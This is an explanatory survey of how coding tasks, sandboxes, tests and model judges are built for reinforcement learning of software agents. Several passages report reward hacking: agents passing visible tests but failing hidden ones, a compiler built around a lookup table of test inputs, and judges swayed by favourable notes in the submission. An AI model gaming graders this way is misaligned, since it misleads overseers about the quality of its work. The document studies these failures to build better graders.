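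To write the tests, an agent turns each requirement in the statement into inputs, including edge cases, runs them on an intact copy of the original code and records the results. It then reviews every check and removes whatever the statement doesn't justify. For example, if the statement requires a certain type of error, the test checks the type but not the wording of the message. If a check depends on a private name and there is no other way to test the behaviour, the task is dropped.

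This method can turn a bug in the original code into a requirement. Reviewing the tests against the statement helps, but an agent derived the statement from the same code, so it may include the same bug.

After the six-container check, agents search each environment for leftover traces of the answer. A coding agent then attempts the task four times, and a reviewer compares the grader's verdicts with its own reading of the solutions. Tasks with a faulty grader are rejected. Finally, a frontier model attempts each task several times, and only tasks with both passes and failures are kept. This removes tasks on which all of that model's rollouts get the same reward.

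The result was 5,545 training tasks from 3,185 codebases in 23 languages, led by Python (21%), TypeScript (18%) and Go (16%). The tasks are fairly large, with a median reference solution that adds or deletes 142 lines, compared with 34 modified lines in SWE-rebench V2.

Ye and colleagues used the tasks to train Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 with GRPO, in groups of 32 rollouts and without dividing by the standard deviation. The model's scores rose on all five outside benchmarks they tried. Three of the gains, along with the result on 200 CodeMidas tasks kept out of training, were:

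| Test | Kind of work | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | repairing reported issues | 10.0% | 21.7% |
| ProgramBench | building whole programs | 4.5% | 21.5% |
| Terminal-Bench v2.1 | working in a terminal | 63.7% | 72.2% |
| CodeMidas validation set | restoring deleted features | 35.0% | 44.7% |

The ProgramBench figure is the share of tasks on which the program passed at least 95% of the tests. The other two benchmarks were SWE-bench Pro, a harder variant of SWE-bench, and RepoZero, on which the model translated code from C to Rust. Practice at restoring deleted features helped with such different work, which is encouraging given the doubts about generalisation in the previous section. But the team didn't train the same model on an equal number of pull-request tasks, so the results don't show whether deleted features or pull requests are the better source of tasks.

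Late in training, the model also made about 40 searches and file reads before its first edit, up from 27. On the validation set, rollouts in which it wrote and ran its own checks passed 4.2 percentage points more often than other rollouts on the same task at the same stage of training. This correlation doesn't prove that the checks caused the extra passes.

To test the effect of the number of tasks, the team trained the model again on random subsets of 1,000 and 3,000 tasks, and on about 8,000 tasks that had not been cleaned or filtered.

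| Training tasks | DeepSWE | CodeMidas validation set |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 unfiltered | 17.1% | 40.2% |
| 1,000 filtered | 17.6% | 41.3% |
| 3,000 filtered | 19.1% | 43.2% |
| 5,545 filtered | 21.7% | 44.7% |

On these two tests, even 1,000 filtered tasks did slightly better than 8,000 unfiltered ones. On SWE-bench Pro, the full filtered set beat the unfiltered one by only 0.59 points. The experiment also removed all the checks at once, so part of the benefit may come from dropping tasks that were too easy or too hard rather than from better graders.

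The evidence that more tasks help is weaker than it looks in the table. The learning curves stop at step 70, and the batch size was 32. If that means 32 tasks per step, the whole run used only 2,240 tasks, so neither the 3,000-task subset nor the full set would have run out. The gap between their validation scores could then be largely chance, since it is only 1.5 points on 200 tasks with three attempts at each.

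### Tasks written by models and simulated services

A language model can also invent the whole task. *GLM-5* describes two methods for terminal work. In the first, a model drafts variations on real examples, and agents turn the drafts into containers with instructions and tests. This produced thousands of environments, and over 90% of the containers built correctly. In the second, an agent writes a task based on a technical web page, runs the validation script and revises the task until it passes.

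Technical pages can supply many tasks on varied subjects, since almost any page can suggest one. But these tasks have no original program to run and no fix that developers have already accepted. When the same model writes the task statement and the tests, validation may succeed only because both contain the same misunderstanding. A container that builds isn't evidence that the task is sensible, and Ege Erdil's complaint that models leave out necessary information when they invent tasks still applies.

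Badertdinov and colleagues exclude projects that won't fit in one container, such as those that need several services or an outside database. But an agent debugging an outage in a company's live systems might need a web server, a database and a monitoring system that all affect one another. A builder can simulate these by putting each service in its own container, but then has to write the fake data, design the fault and return every service to the same state before each rollout. That work helps explain the $300,000 price quoted earlier for a faithful copy of a product like Slack.

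In *BEAM MODEL TECHNICAL REPORT* (2026), Reflection, an American developer of open-weight models, describes a system that supports tasks that run across several containers. The agent works in one container and sends requests to supporting services in the others, which it shouldn't be able to modify directly.

### Running thousands of sandboxes at once

Reflection generated over 100 million rollouts in about four weeks while training Beam, an average of about 41 a second. If each had used a sandbox for six minutes, roughly 15,000 sandboxes would have been running at any moment. The real number could be quite different, because some rollouts, such as those on mathematics problems, may not need a sandbox, and long coding tasks can take far more than six minutes.

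Container images take up a lot of space at this scale. *SWE-MiniSandbox* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that SWE-Gym, an earlier dataset, used 6 terabytes for about 2,400 tasks, or 2.5 gigabytes each. At that rate, SWE-Universe's 807,693 tasks would need about 2 petabytes. The Alibaba team reduces this by storing a single copy of the parts that images share. Yuan and colleagues do without containers and give each Python task a private directory with its own libraries. Preparing an environment took about 24 seconds, compared with 90 for containers, and small models trained either way reached similar scores. However, they kept only the tasks that worked with default installation commands, so the savings may not carry over to projects that are harder to install.

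Reflection kept containers and spread its sandboxes over more than 20 clusters of machines, in four regions and with two cloud providers, because it had to create sandboxes faster than the software managing a single cluster could handle. A central gateway chooses a cluster for each new sandbox. It sends repeated attempts at a task to the same clusters when they have room, because those machines may already hold the right image. The machines also keep common base images ready and download other parts of an image only when a program needs them.

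Isolation matters too, because the agent runs whatever code it likes. Reflection first used gVisor, which places a protective layer between a container and the machine's operating system. Some complex tasks hit subtle bugs there because the layer didn't behave exactly like Linux. Reflection moved those tasks to small virtual machines, which are closer to the real thing. Agents also need to install packages, so the system can redirect their downloads to internal copies, which reduces the dependence on outside sites. (It blocks other traffic partly to prevent cheating.)

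When rollouts run on many machines, some fail for reasons unrelated to the agent. When the servers running Beam failed, Reflection restarted the interrupted rollouts from the original prompt, but one batch still lost about 7% of its groups to a large fault. If a sandbox crashes and the grader records a zero, GRPO treats the crash as a bad attempt. Zhipu AI therefore records why each rollout failed and discards those that ended because the environment crashed. If more than half of a group's rollouts are still valid, it repeats some of them to fill the gaps. Otherwise it drops the group.

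## Writing tests that can grade another programmer's code

The tests that come with a pull request are usually regression tests, meant to catch later changes that break working code. If they are used to grade another programmer's solution to the same problem, they can fail a correct solution or pass an incorrect one.

Ege Erdil of Mechanize explains that a developer who adds five tests to a pull request wouldn't merge any other pull request just because it passed them. They would still want to read the code and try the feature. But a lab that uses those five tests as its grader accepts every pull request that passes them, without reading the code.

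### The missing name and the vanishing text

Erdil's example of a job application form shows how a test can reject good work. An issue asks for another text box at the bottom of the form, where applicants can describe their background. The developers' test opens the page in an automated browser and finds the box by its ID in the HTML. Testing frameworks often work this way because an ID is easier for a program to use than a position on the screen.

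The issue doesn't specify the ID, so the developers might choose "background" and another programmer might choose "additional-info". Applicants would see no difference, but the test would fail on the other programmer's code because it looks for a box with the ID "background".

The pop-up window that closes when a user drags the mouse too far is the opposite case, a faulty feature that passes the usual test. Max Niederman of Mechanize points out that a drag is awkward to test because it needs a start, a path and an end, which change with the page layout. A test writer who thinks of this bug can check for it in a few lines of code. The test would type a sentence, press the mouse button inside the text box, release it outside the pop-up, and check that the window is still open with the sentence in it.

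Human reviewers have mostly looked for unfair tests. Those who selected SWE-bench Verified asked whether a solver could reasonably pass the tests given only the issue. They missed some unfair tests. Yang, Erdil and Besiroglu (2026), in *Introducing GBA Eval*, cite an OpenAI analysis in which nearly 60% of a subset of the problems had tests that would reject correct solutions. Even a perfect review of this kind wouldn't have caught the pop-up bug, because its tests are fair but don't check enough.

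A builder therefore has to loosen some tests and add others, and each added test is another chance to reject a sound solution.

### What a test may demand

Scale Labs' *SWE Atlas*, a benchmark that includes test writing, distinguishes three kinds of test. A unit test checks one function or class by itself. An integration test checks that several parts work together, and an acceptance test checks the whole application against its requirements.

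Unit tests run quickly and show a developer where a fault is, so they are useful in a project's own test suite. They are weaker as graders because another programmer may not have written the functions they call. For the password form, a unit test might call the developers' length-checking function. An acceptance test would submit a 12-character password through the page and check that the new account exists, which works however the programmer organised the code.

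Acceptance tests take longer to run, and they can fail because a page loads slowly. They also don't fully remove the naming problem, since the test on the job application form still has to find the text box. It could look for a visible label, but the issue may not specify that either. The builder could write a more tolerant test, which accepts any new text box whose contents the site saves, or could put the ID in the prompt. The second option takes one line and makes the test fair, but it makes the prompt look a little less like a real request and hints at what the grader will check.

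Specifying too much in the prompt removes the hard part of the task. Erdil notes that engineers asked for a feature don't usually get a detailed list of requirements. If the prompt for the pop-up said that a drag ending outside the window must not close it, the task would mostly measure whether the model can follow instructions. The builder wanted to know whether the model would think of that requirement on its own.

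One reasonable rule is to test an unstated requirement only if a competent engineer with the prompt and the repository could be expected to know it. For example, a test can fairly check that a pop-up doesn't throw away what the user typed, but not that the code uses the ID the developers picked, which nobody could know. METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, applied a similar rule by hand for its *Research Update* (2025). Its staff read every issue they used and judged that none of them required private knowledge. Yang and colleagues write that when a prompt is vague, a model that works out which of several readings will score best has shown a useful ability, but a different one from doing the task.

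### Tests the agent can see

METR's researchers also hid the tests. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet implement each issue in full and then ran the tests from the human developer's pull request on its code. They reasoned that an agent is much less likely to game tests it can't see.

Showing an agent some tests has benefits, though. Developers often hand over a failing test with a bug report. Visible tests also settle questions about names and formats, and on a long task they let the agent check its progress. But the agent may write code that works for those tests and little else.

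In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) tried to measure that risk by giving each task two test suites. The agent can see and run the first, which tests each feature separately. The second is hidden and tests the same features in combination. If the task is to build a database, for example, the visible tests check separately that the database can join two tables, group rows and filter the groups. A hidden test might do all three in one query. The hidden tests add no new requirements, and a reference program for each task passes both suites, so full marks are possible.

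The measure is the visible pass rate minus the hidden pass rate. An agent that passes 98% of the visible tests and 55% of the hidden ones has a gap of 43 percentage points. The reference programs for the 30 tasks range from a JSON parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000 lines.

Agents scored close to full marks on the visible tests in almost every setting, but their scores on the hidden tests varied widely. For Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the gap between visible and hidden scores was roughly 43 to 48 points under each of three methods for choosing which version of the program to refine next. Letting agents refine their programs for longer didn't reliably close the gap, and in several settings the worst cases got worse.

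The gap also grew with the size of the reference program. Zhao and colleagues report an increase of 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code in their abstract, but the body of the paper gives about 27 points, and only for the 90th-percentile gap, which the worst tenth of runs exceed. Size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21). Still, the largest gap was 21 points on programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points on those over 25,000 lines, where a program passed every visible test and no hidden ones.

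Part of this growth may come from how thinly the visible tests cover the larger programs:

| Reference program | Tasks | Average lines | Average visible tests | Visible tests per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10,000 lines | 9 | 5,100 | 53 | 10.4 |
| 10,000 to 25,000 | 13 | 13,800 | 66 | 4.8 |
| Over 25,000 | 8 | 45,600 | 54 | 1.2 |

The programs in the last group are about nine times as long as those in the first but have almost the same number of visible tests. Zhao and colleagues offer a similar explanation, that connections between a program's parts multiply much faster than tests of single features. An experiment that kept the number of tests per line constant would show how much of the effect remains. Until someone runs it, a builder should assume a test suite big enough for a small program will be too weak for a large one.

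Zhao and colleagues call their measure the "reward hacking gap", but it is safer to treat it as the amount by which a visible score overstates the quality of the program, whatever the cause. The name clearly fits one case, in which an agent that was supposed to write a compiler produced 2,900 lines built around a lookup table of the test inputs. However, a database that can join tables and group rows but fails when a query does both may simply have a bug. Models with higher scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, also had smaller gaps, as one would expect if the gap partly measured ordinary programming skill.

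This is a reason to base the reward on hidden tests that combine features, perhaps with a few visible tests that the agent can work with. Hiding the tests isn't enough, because over many tasks a model can still learn what such tests usually check.

### Comparing with a program that already works

Someone normally has to decide the right answer for every test, which limits how many tests a builder can write. If a correct program already exists, the grader can run it and the agent's program on the same inputs and compare the outputs.

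The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* describes MirrorCode, a benchmark from Epoch AI and METR in which agents rebuild 25 existing programs without seeing the source code. Agents can design each program however they like, but its output must match the original's exactly, including on hidden tests. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines in 14 hours, for $251.

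Comparing a program's output with a reference program's only works when there is one right output. Two sign-up pages can both be good without matching pixel for pixel. The reference program's bugs also become part of the specification, as they can in CodeMidas.

A reference program makes random inputs much more useful because it can compute the right answer for any of them. An agent can't store answers for inputs that haven't been generated yet, so fresh inputs would have defeated the lookup-table compiler. All the rollouts in a GRPO group should get the same random inputs, or some will score higher just because their inputs were easier.

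Random inputs can also work without a reference program if the builder can state a rule that should always hold. For the pop-up, the rule might be that text stays in the box after any drag that starts there. Suppose the text box covers 5% of the screen and the pop-up covers 25%. A drag between two random points starts in the box and ends outside the pop-up about 3.75% of the time (0.05 × 0.75), so 100 random drags would have about a 98% chance of triggering the bug at least once, without anyone having to think of that drag in advance.

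Purely random inputs don't get very deep into a complicated program, however. For example, random button presses will probably never finish the first level of a game. Language models that simulate users aren't a good substitute, according to Erdil, because hundreds of them will do much the same things. The builder can instruct each one to behave differently, but then has to think of the different behaviors.

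Models still struggle to write tests for other people's code. On the 90 test-writing tasks in SWE Atlas, the best models score under 45%. The benchmark also requires clean code that follows the project's conventions, so models lose some points for reasons other than failing to catch bugs. Even so, the low scores are a reason to have a person check tests that a model writes.

### Grading a Game Boy emulator frame by frame

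Mechanize published GBA Eval in May 2026 as an example of careful grading on a single large task. The agent gets 24 hours to write an emulator for the Game Boy Advance, a program that imitates Nintendo's handheld console so that its games run on another computer. It must write the emulator from scratch in Rust, to run in a web browser. While working, the agent can run a reference emulator with any game and any button presses and see the result.

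The grading depends on the console being deterministic, meaning that the same game and button presses always produce the same pictures. The console itself has no time-of-day clock or analog controls, and anything in a game that looks random comes from the exact timing of the player's inputs. Yang and colleagues left out the few games whose cartridges contained extra hardware, such as a motion or sunlight sensor. To grade a web application this way, a builder would first have to hold the date, the network responses and every source of random numbers constant.

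To make a test, the team records a sequence of inputs that plays part of a game, such as the first few levels. The grader loads the game into the agent's emulator and a reference emulator, gives them the same inputs, and compares the two pictures at every frame. It can also compare the sound. The reference is Mesen2, an open-source emulator with a reputation for accuracy, modified only so that the grader can control it one frame at a time and replay inputs. An agent's emulator would lose marks if it matched the real console where Mesen2 didn't.

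Replaying inputs is very sensitive to timing. The emulator developer endrift (2015) tried playing back a recorded run of *Sonic Advance* on a real console. After endrift spent several hours adjusting the recording to the console's timing, the playback stayed in step for 200 seconds, a little way into the fourth stage. If an emulator runs slightly late, a jump can come too late and the character dies. Every later frame may then be wrong, even if the emulator draws its own version of the game perfectly. A score that counts matching frames would therefore penalize an early slip much more than a late one. Many short recordings reduce the problem, but they are less likely to reach the later parts of a game.

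In Epoch AI's description, replayed gameplay counts for most of the overall score. The rest comes from audio tests and "procedural" tests, which run programs that exercise particular pieces of the hardware. Emulator developers have traditionally relied on small test programs like these and on checks that games start up. tikevin83's *GB TAS Verification as Test Automation for Gambatte Speedrun* proposes testing emulators of the original Game Boy with recorded playthroughs that people have already verified on a real console.

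Stephen Yang says models' scores would be much higher if the grader only checked whether games reached the start screen. The emulators they write usually start games correctly but fail once somebody plays. He blames the way the models test their own work. Most write tests that start the game without pressing any buttons. More capable models, such as Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, may press a button to get past the start menu, but none of them play the games. Although the models have a correct emulator to compare against, their tests never reach the situations where their own emulators fail.

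That matters because, in a program this complicated, correct behaviour at the start is weak evidence of correct behaviour later. Erdil describes bugs that appear once every million, ten million or billion frames. At about 60 frames a second, a thousand frames last 17 seconds, a million last more than four and a half hours, and a billion last about 193 days. He compares this to looking for security holes. Ten hours of searching without finding one gives some confidence that the next ten or twenty hours won't find one either, but very little confidence about the next ten thousand.

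The same arithmetic limits the grader. A ten-minute recording contains about 36,000 frames, so it has about a 3.5% chance of hitting a bug that occurs at random once in a million frames. Twenty such recordings together have a 51% chance. Replay tests are much better than checking the start screen, but an emulator that passes all of them could still have bugs that frustrate someone who plays for a weekend.

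Yang's account of where the emulators fail is plausible, but it comes from the company that built the test. Epoch AI takes its results from the benchmark's public leaderboard, so its page isn't an independent check of those results. GBA Eval is also a single task, and Yang and colleagues warn that models may not rank the same on it as they do at software engineering in general.

### Full marks or partial credit

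A grader that requires every test to pass gives a nearly correct program the same score as an empty file. The Decoder reports that when models fail to rebuild a MirrorCode program, they typically still pass at least 90% of the tests. Claude Opus 4.7 had the best solve rate, 56%, but no model solved any of the largest tasks. If a lab trained on those tasks with an all-or-nothing reward, whole groups of rollouts would score zero and provide no training signal for GRPO.

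Partial credit gives the algorithm different scores to compare, but scoring by the share of all tests passed can reward an agent for doing nothing. If a repository has 500 tests that pass before the fix and three that fail, an agent that changes nothing scores 500 out of 503, or 99.4%. A better formula counts only the three tests that the fix should make pass, and gives no credit if the agent breaks any of the others.

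GRPO usually divides by the group's standard deviation, which can also turn small differences in reward into large advantages. Suppose six of eight rollouts pass 90% of the tests and two pass 92%. The mean is 90.5% and the standard deviation about 0.87 points, so the better two get an advantage of +1.73 and the others −0.58. These are the same advantages as in the first worked example, where two rollouts solved the task and six failed. If the extra 2% are trivial tests, the model is pushed as strongly towards passing them as it would be towards solving the problem.

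Tests also differ in importance. A sign-up page that accepts 12-character passwords and locks out every existing user might pass most of its tests, but no developer would merge it. All-or-nothing credit suits a small bug fix, where the user wants the bug gone and nothing else broken. For a large program built from scratch, partial credit makes sense if the grader gives the most weight to what users would notice, as GBA Eval does with gameplay, because an emulator that plays half its games correctly is better than one that plays none.

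### Credit for single steps

Partial credit still gives every step in a rollout the same advantage, including the pointless ones. In *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) try to find out which steps mattered by going back to earlier steps and trying different actions.

After a rollout ends, their method picks up to four steps at which the model was unsure what to do, with a preference for file edits and shell commands over simply reading files. For each one, it restores the sandbox to its state just before that step. The model then takes a different action and carries on to the end, and the grader scores the result. The advantage of the original step is the difference between the two rewards:

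Aₜ = R(original rollout) − R(alternative from step t)

With rewards of 1 and 0, there are four possible outcomes:

| Original rollout | Alternative | Advantage of the step |
|---|---|---|
| passes | fails | +1 |
| passes | passes | 0 |
| fails | fails | 0 |
| fails | passes | −1 |

The other steps get the rollout's reward minus the group's average, since this version of GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation. In the password example, with two passes out of eight, every step of a passing rollout would normally get +0.75. If one selected step was the agent's decision to search the server code for a second length check, and the alternative skips the search and fails, the decision gets +1. If another selected step was a useless command, and the alternative passes without it, the command gets 0. The alternatives only help to score the original steps, and the model doesn't train on them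 directly.

Li and colleagues tested this on a model with 14 billion weights. It solved 41.7% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 36.4% for ordinary GRPO with the same number of original rollouts. Because of the replays, the new method used 321 GPU-hours, while GRPO used 188. When the researchers let GRPO run for the same length of time on the same hardware, it reached only 36.7%, so the five-point advantage doesn't seem to come from extra computing alone. They haven't shown that the advantage would be as large for a frontier model.

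One alternative per step gives a noisy estimate. Suppose a step makes no difference, and the model would pass half the time either way. The original and the alternative will still have different results half the time by chance, and the step will get +1 or −1 when it should get 0. Over many rollouts these errors should cancel out, but any single score is unreliable.

The method also requires a sandbox that can return to an earlier state reliably and with little overhead. Restoring files is easy, but restoring a running server and a half-filled database is harder. The researchers reran each candidate task three times to check that it behaved consistently, and trained on the 3,472 tasks that passed.

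Step-level credit doesn't reduce the need for good tests either, because the grader now scores up to five endings per rollout instead of one. Suppose an agent writes code that handles only the passwords in the tests, and its rollout passes, while the alternative attempts a general fix, makes a mistake and fails the tests. The method then gives the shortcut step +1, whereas ordinary GRPO would have given every step in the rollout +0.75.

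## Grading qualities that tests cannot check

Two agents can add the same feature and pass the same tests but write code of very different quality. One might reuse a function the project already has, while the other pastes in a second copy, so that later changes have to be made in both places. A researcher told Barber and Denain that many solutions pass a task's unit tests but some make better engineering trade-offs. A grader that only runs tests gives every passing solution the same reward.

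Some of what matters in a coding agent's work is outside the code. Users often make short, ambiguous requests, and a good engineer works out most of what they mean from the project and asks about the rest. To grade this kind of work, builders write a list of criteria called a rubric. They usually have a language model, called a model judge, decide whether an attempt meets each criterion.

### A rubric for one request

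Take the request "add export to this app", where the app tracks a company's expenses. Employees can see only their own expenses, the list page has filters for date and category, and an import page accepts CSV files, a plain-text format for tables. Tests can check that the export button produces a file with the right amounts in it. This short rubric, invented as an illustration, tries to cover some of the rest:

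| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| The export uses the app's existing permission check, so employees can't download each other's expenses | 3 |
| The export reuses the list page's filtering code instead of copying it | 2 |
| The code is clean and well designed | 2 |
| The agent asks the user which file format to use | 2 |

The first two criteria are good because they name something a judge can find in the code, and the way the app already works justifies both. The third is too vague, because a judge could fail an attempt for its long functions or pass the same attempt for its clear names.

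The fourth criterion rewards a question that wastes the user's time, since the import page already shows that the app uses CSV. Training on it would teach the model to ask more questions like that. Ege Erdil of Mechanize gives a similar example from writing, a criterion that penalises the passive voice. It covers only a small part of good writing and marks down writers who use the passive well.

Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, use weights of 1 for a criterion that is nice to have, 2 for an important one and 3 for an essential one. The judge gives each criterion a 1 or a 0, and the score is:

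S = sum of (weight × verdict) / sum of weights

Suppose attempt A lets employees download each other's expenses but meets the other three criteria, scoring 6/9 (0.67). Attempt B respects the permissions, reuses the filtering code and chooses CSV without asking. It scores 7/9 (0.78) if the judge considers its code clean and 5/9 (0.56) if not. Whether B outscores the attempt that leaks data therefore depends on the vague criterion.

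A weighted average also lets an attempt make up for a serious fault with minor virtues. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), which describes a general method not specific to coding, has a category of "essential" criteria whose omission invalidates the answer, but a high weight alone can't enforce that. Shi, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Who Grades the Graders?*, saw the problem in 38 office tasks for agents that operate a computer. They replaced the most important number in each finished document with a wrong one. In 13 cases an individual check caught the error, but the averaged score fell by only 0.4% to 10.7%. They recommend "hard gates", criteria that fail the whole attempt if they aren't met, with detailed scores for everything else. With the permission check as a gate, attempt A would score zero.

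### From reading the change to running the program

The simplest judge reads the request and the agent's change, then gives a score. Raghavendra and colleagues at Scale AI compared this with a judge that follows a rubric written for the particular repository. To create the rubric, an agent explores the code and writes 13 to 26 criteria. These cover the location and extent of the edits, whether the edits meet the request, whether they weaken tests or make other improper changes, and whether the code should run as intended.

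Two open models each attempted all 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified 16 times. Each method chose one attempt per problem, and the benchmark's hidden tests showed whether that attempt was right.

| Method of choosing | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 22.6% | 39.6% |
| Tests written by an agent | 33.6% | 49.0% |
| Judge that reads the change | 37.1% | 50.2% |
| Judge with a repository-specific rubric | 40.6% | 54.2% |
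| Perfect choice | 51.4% | 65.6% |

The rubric closed 56–63% of the gap between random and perfect choice, and the simple reading closed 41–50%. The judge saw only the problem statement, the rubric and the final change. The researchers withheld the record of how the agent had worked because earlier research had found that an agent's reasoning could sway the verdict.

This experiment measures how well a rubric predicts test results, so it reveals little about qualities the tests miss. The attempts that passed the tests but scored below 0.7 on the rubric are more relevant. Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-5 classify the rubric's objections to these attempts on a sample of 100 problems. It labelled 54% useful, most often because the fix missed the root cause or an edge case, and 46% not useful, for example because the rubric required one particular fix. By GPT-5's judgment, then, nearly half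 of the rubric's extra strictness was misplaced.

The original developers' fixes averaged above 0.8 on these rubrics, but sometimes lost marks for where they changed the code. *SWE-TRACE* (2026), which uses rubrics to reward an agent's working process, also includes criteria for which files and functions the agent should change. Such criteria can penalise a sound fix made elsewhere.

A judge with tools can run the program as well as read it. For the export feature, it could log in as two different employees, click the button and compare the files. It would need its own sandbox, and it could find faults only in the parts of the program it reached.

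Stephen Yang of Mechanize expects a model judge to do badly on GBA Eval, the company's Game Boy Advance emulator task. The judge could tell whether the emulator compiles and loads a game, but it couldn't play well enough to reach most of the bugs. Even with recordings of people playing, it might misjudge which of two pictures was better. When Yang gave frontier models five or six hours to work out the button presses for a platform game, they usually reached the first platform but not the second. A lab could run a hundred judges in parallel, but Yang estimates the cost at dozens or hundreds of dollars per game, and Erdil thinks even hundreds is optimistic. A person can record a playthrough in about half an hour.

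A judge may also lack information without lowering its score. In the office tasks, Shi and colleagues gave a judge a financial memo they knew was perfect, but their software passed on only the text and tables, not the charts. The memo scored 0.5, and the judge still marked the chart criteria as met while stating that it couldn't verify them. When a vision model also processed the charts, the score rose to 0.98. Similarly, a judge that reads only source code can't see what appears on the screen.

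### How often judges agree with people

Judges do well on narrow questions. *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026) used a judge to decide whether a reported security flaw matched a known flaw. The judge agreed with two doctoral students in security on 48 of 50 reports. With only 50 reports, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from 87% to 99%.

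*ProjDevBench* (2026) asked a model a broader question, whether a whole software project broke any of the task's explicit rules. The model's answer matched the experts' majority vote 85.2% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.71. The model's scores for readability and organisation also correlated strongly with the experts' ratings, but those ratings were averaged over several experts, which hides any disagreement among them about what good code looks like.

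Agreement is weaker on some matters of taste. In *Balancing Usefulness and Naturalness* (2026), a judge rated code review comments rather than code. Its kappa against human raters was 1.00 for civility, 0.76 for conciseness and 0.64 for clarity. With partial credit for near misses, kappa for clarity rose to 0.97, so most disagreements were small. Small errors may not matter for sorting comments into good and bad, but they matter more in GRPO, where a one-point difference may be all that separates the attempts in a group.

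Older studies of LLM judges give mixed results. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Software Engineering* (2025), a literature review, reports a correlation of 0.81 between a judge's scores and human scores for translated code, compared with only 0.34 for the best traditional text metric. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) had eight models judge whether 2,686 Java and Python functions were correct, and even the best, GPT-4-turbo, was often wrong. Current models are much stronger, so GPT-4-turbo's error rate is a poor guide to theirs. Still, *Evaluating LLM-Generated Code* (2026) points out that a high correlation with human scores doesn't prove a judge can safely replace human reviewers.

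### Comments that change the verdict

A judge can also respond to claims about the code. Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, gave judges pairs of answers to a coding problem, in which one answer was known to be better. They added to the prompt a short note favouring one answer, without changing the code. In some notes, they described that answer as a refined version or as the work of a well-known model. In others, they cited an expert handbook or claimed that 90% of developers preferred the answer's style.

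The notes tended to raise accuracy when they favoured the better answer and lower it when they favoured the worse one. The largest drop for a GPT-based judge came on test writing, where accuracy fell from 77.46% to 62.51% with a note that one answer had rich formatting and engaging trivia. Guessing would score 50%, so the note removed more than half of the judge's advantage over chance. The other two judges were small open models with 3 and 4 billion weights, and one gave a verdict in the required format only about 44% of the time.

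In training, the agent writes the comments and the closing summary that the judge may read. If confident comments raise the score, GRPO will reinforce them. A builder can remove the summary, and even the comments, before judging correctness, but not if the rubric also covers documentation.

A judge can give different scores to identical work. Shi and colleagues gave their judge three identical copies of one piece of work, and it returned 0.0, 0.125 and 0.175. If those copies were a GRPO group, their advantages would be −1.36, +0.34 and +1.02, so the algorithm would push the model away from one copy and towards the other two.

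### Using a judge after the tests

One remedy is to give the judge fewer decisions. Shi and colleagues start with a rubric written by people, turn every criterion that a program can check accurately into a program, and leave the rest to the judge. The programs also passed 99.5% of the items that the judge had passed, but Shi and colleagues don't report the agreement rate for the items it failed. In the export rubric, the permission check could become a test that logs in as one employee and tries to download another's expenses.

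The builder then has to combine the two kinds of score. Adding them can give elegant but broken code a higher score than plain code that works. Where tests can establish correctness, Masud and colleagues recommend rewarding these secondary qualities only when the code is correct. They describe Posterior-GRPO, which rewards good reasoning only if the resulting program passes its tests.

The same idea works for code quality. Suppose a failed attempt gets 0, and an attempt that passes gets 1 plus half the judge's score. In a group of eight with two passes, the judge gives one 0.9 and the other 0.3, so their rewards are 1.45 and 1.15. Their advantages are about +1.98 and +1.45, and each failure gets −0.57. With tests alone, both passes would have received +1.73. The judge's score shifts some of the credit to the better-designed solution, but it can't raise the reward of a failed attempt.

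When all eight attempts pass the tests, the group can still provide a training signal, but only through differences in the judge's scores. Dividing by the standard deviation can then turn a gap of a tenth of a point into a large advantage, as it can with partial credit for tests.

The tests' own errors remain. A correct solution that a bad test rejects never reaches the judge.

### Ambiguous requests and when to ask

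Deleting the bad criterion about file formats doesn't teach an agent to ask questions when it should. Erdil compares the agent to an employee, who will make serious mistakes if they never raise anything with a manager but isn't much help if they raise every small decision. Whether to ask can depend on a detail that the agent has to discover. An agent told to build an app and run the tests normally shouldn't ask how to build it, but it should ask if it finds two build configurations and the tests pass in only one of them.

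A good task of this kind needs an answer that the agent can work out from the context but that isn't obvious. Task authors can easily mistake their own preference for that answer. For example, some users are annoyed when an agent pushes to the main branch without permission, while others are annoyed when it stops to ask. If nothing in the task shows which kind of user the agent is working for, a grader that penalises pushing just teaches it the author's preference. Max Niederman of Mechanize adds that authors often don't notice the ambiguity because they know what they meant.

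A builder could make the author's assumptions easier to see by writing tasks in pairs that differ in one detail. In the first version of the export task, the agent has everything it needs and should start work. In the second, each expense also has a confidential note from the accountant, and nothing shows whether exports should include it. The agent should ask about the notes but still not about the file format. An agent that always asks or never asks will fail one of the two versions. A program can count the questions, and the judge only has to decide whether any concern the notes.

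One way to train an agent to ask questions when it should is to simulate a user who can answer them. Barber and Denain found growing interest in training environments with several exchanges between agent and user, while evaluations typically had only one. Another option is to use transcripts of real work. Erdil guesses that labs find transcripts in which a user objected to a destructive action, return to the turn where the agent took it, and train the model to act differently. He thinks this might work for single actions, but it is often hard to tell from a transcript that a user was annoyed because the agent failed to ask a question much earlier.

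The agreement studies above tested judges on code, security reports and review comments. They don't show how well a judge can tell a necessary question from a trivial one.

### Work that only looks good

Mechanize argues that contractors who know little about how people use the product will struggle to write these tasks, partly because they get little feedback. A task author can check whether an agent could cheat a grader by having a model try, but may not find out about a misjudged ambiguous request until a lab has trained on the task and released the model. Users then complain that the model is annoying, often without knowing why, and someone at the lab has to trace the complaint back to the task.

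A task author with unusual taste makes this worse. If an author likes being asked about every detail, all of their tasks will push the model towards asking, and buying more tasks from them won't cancel the error. Yang says such tasks can train a model towards the opposite of what most users want.

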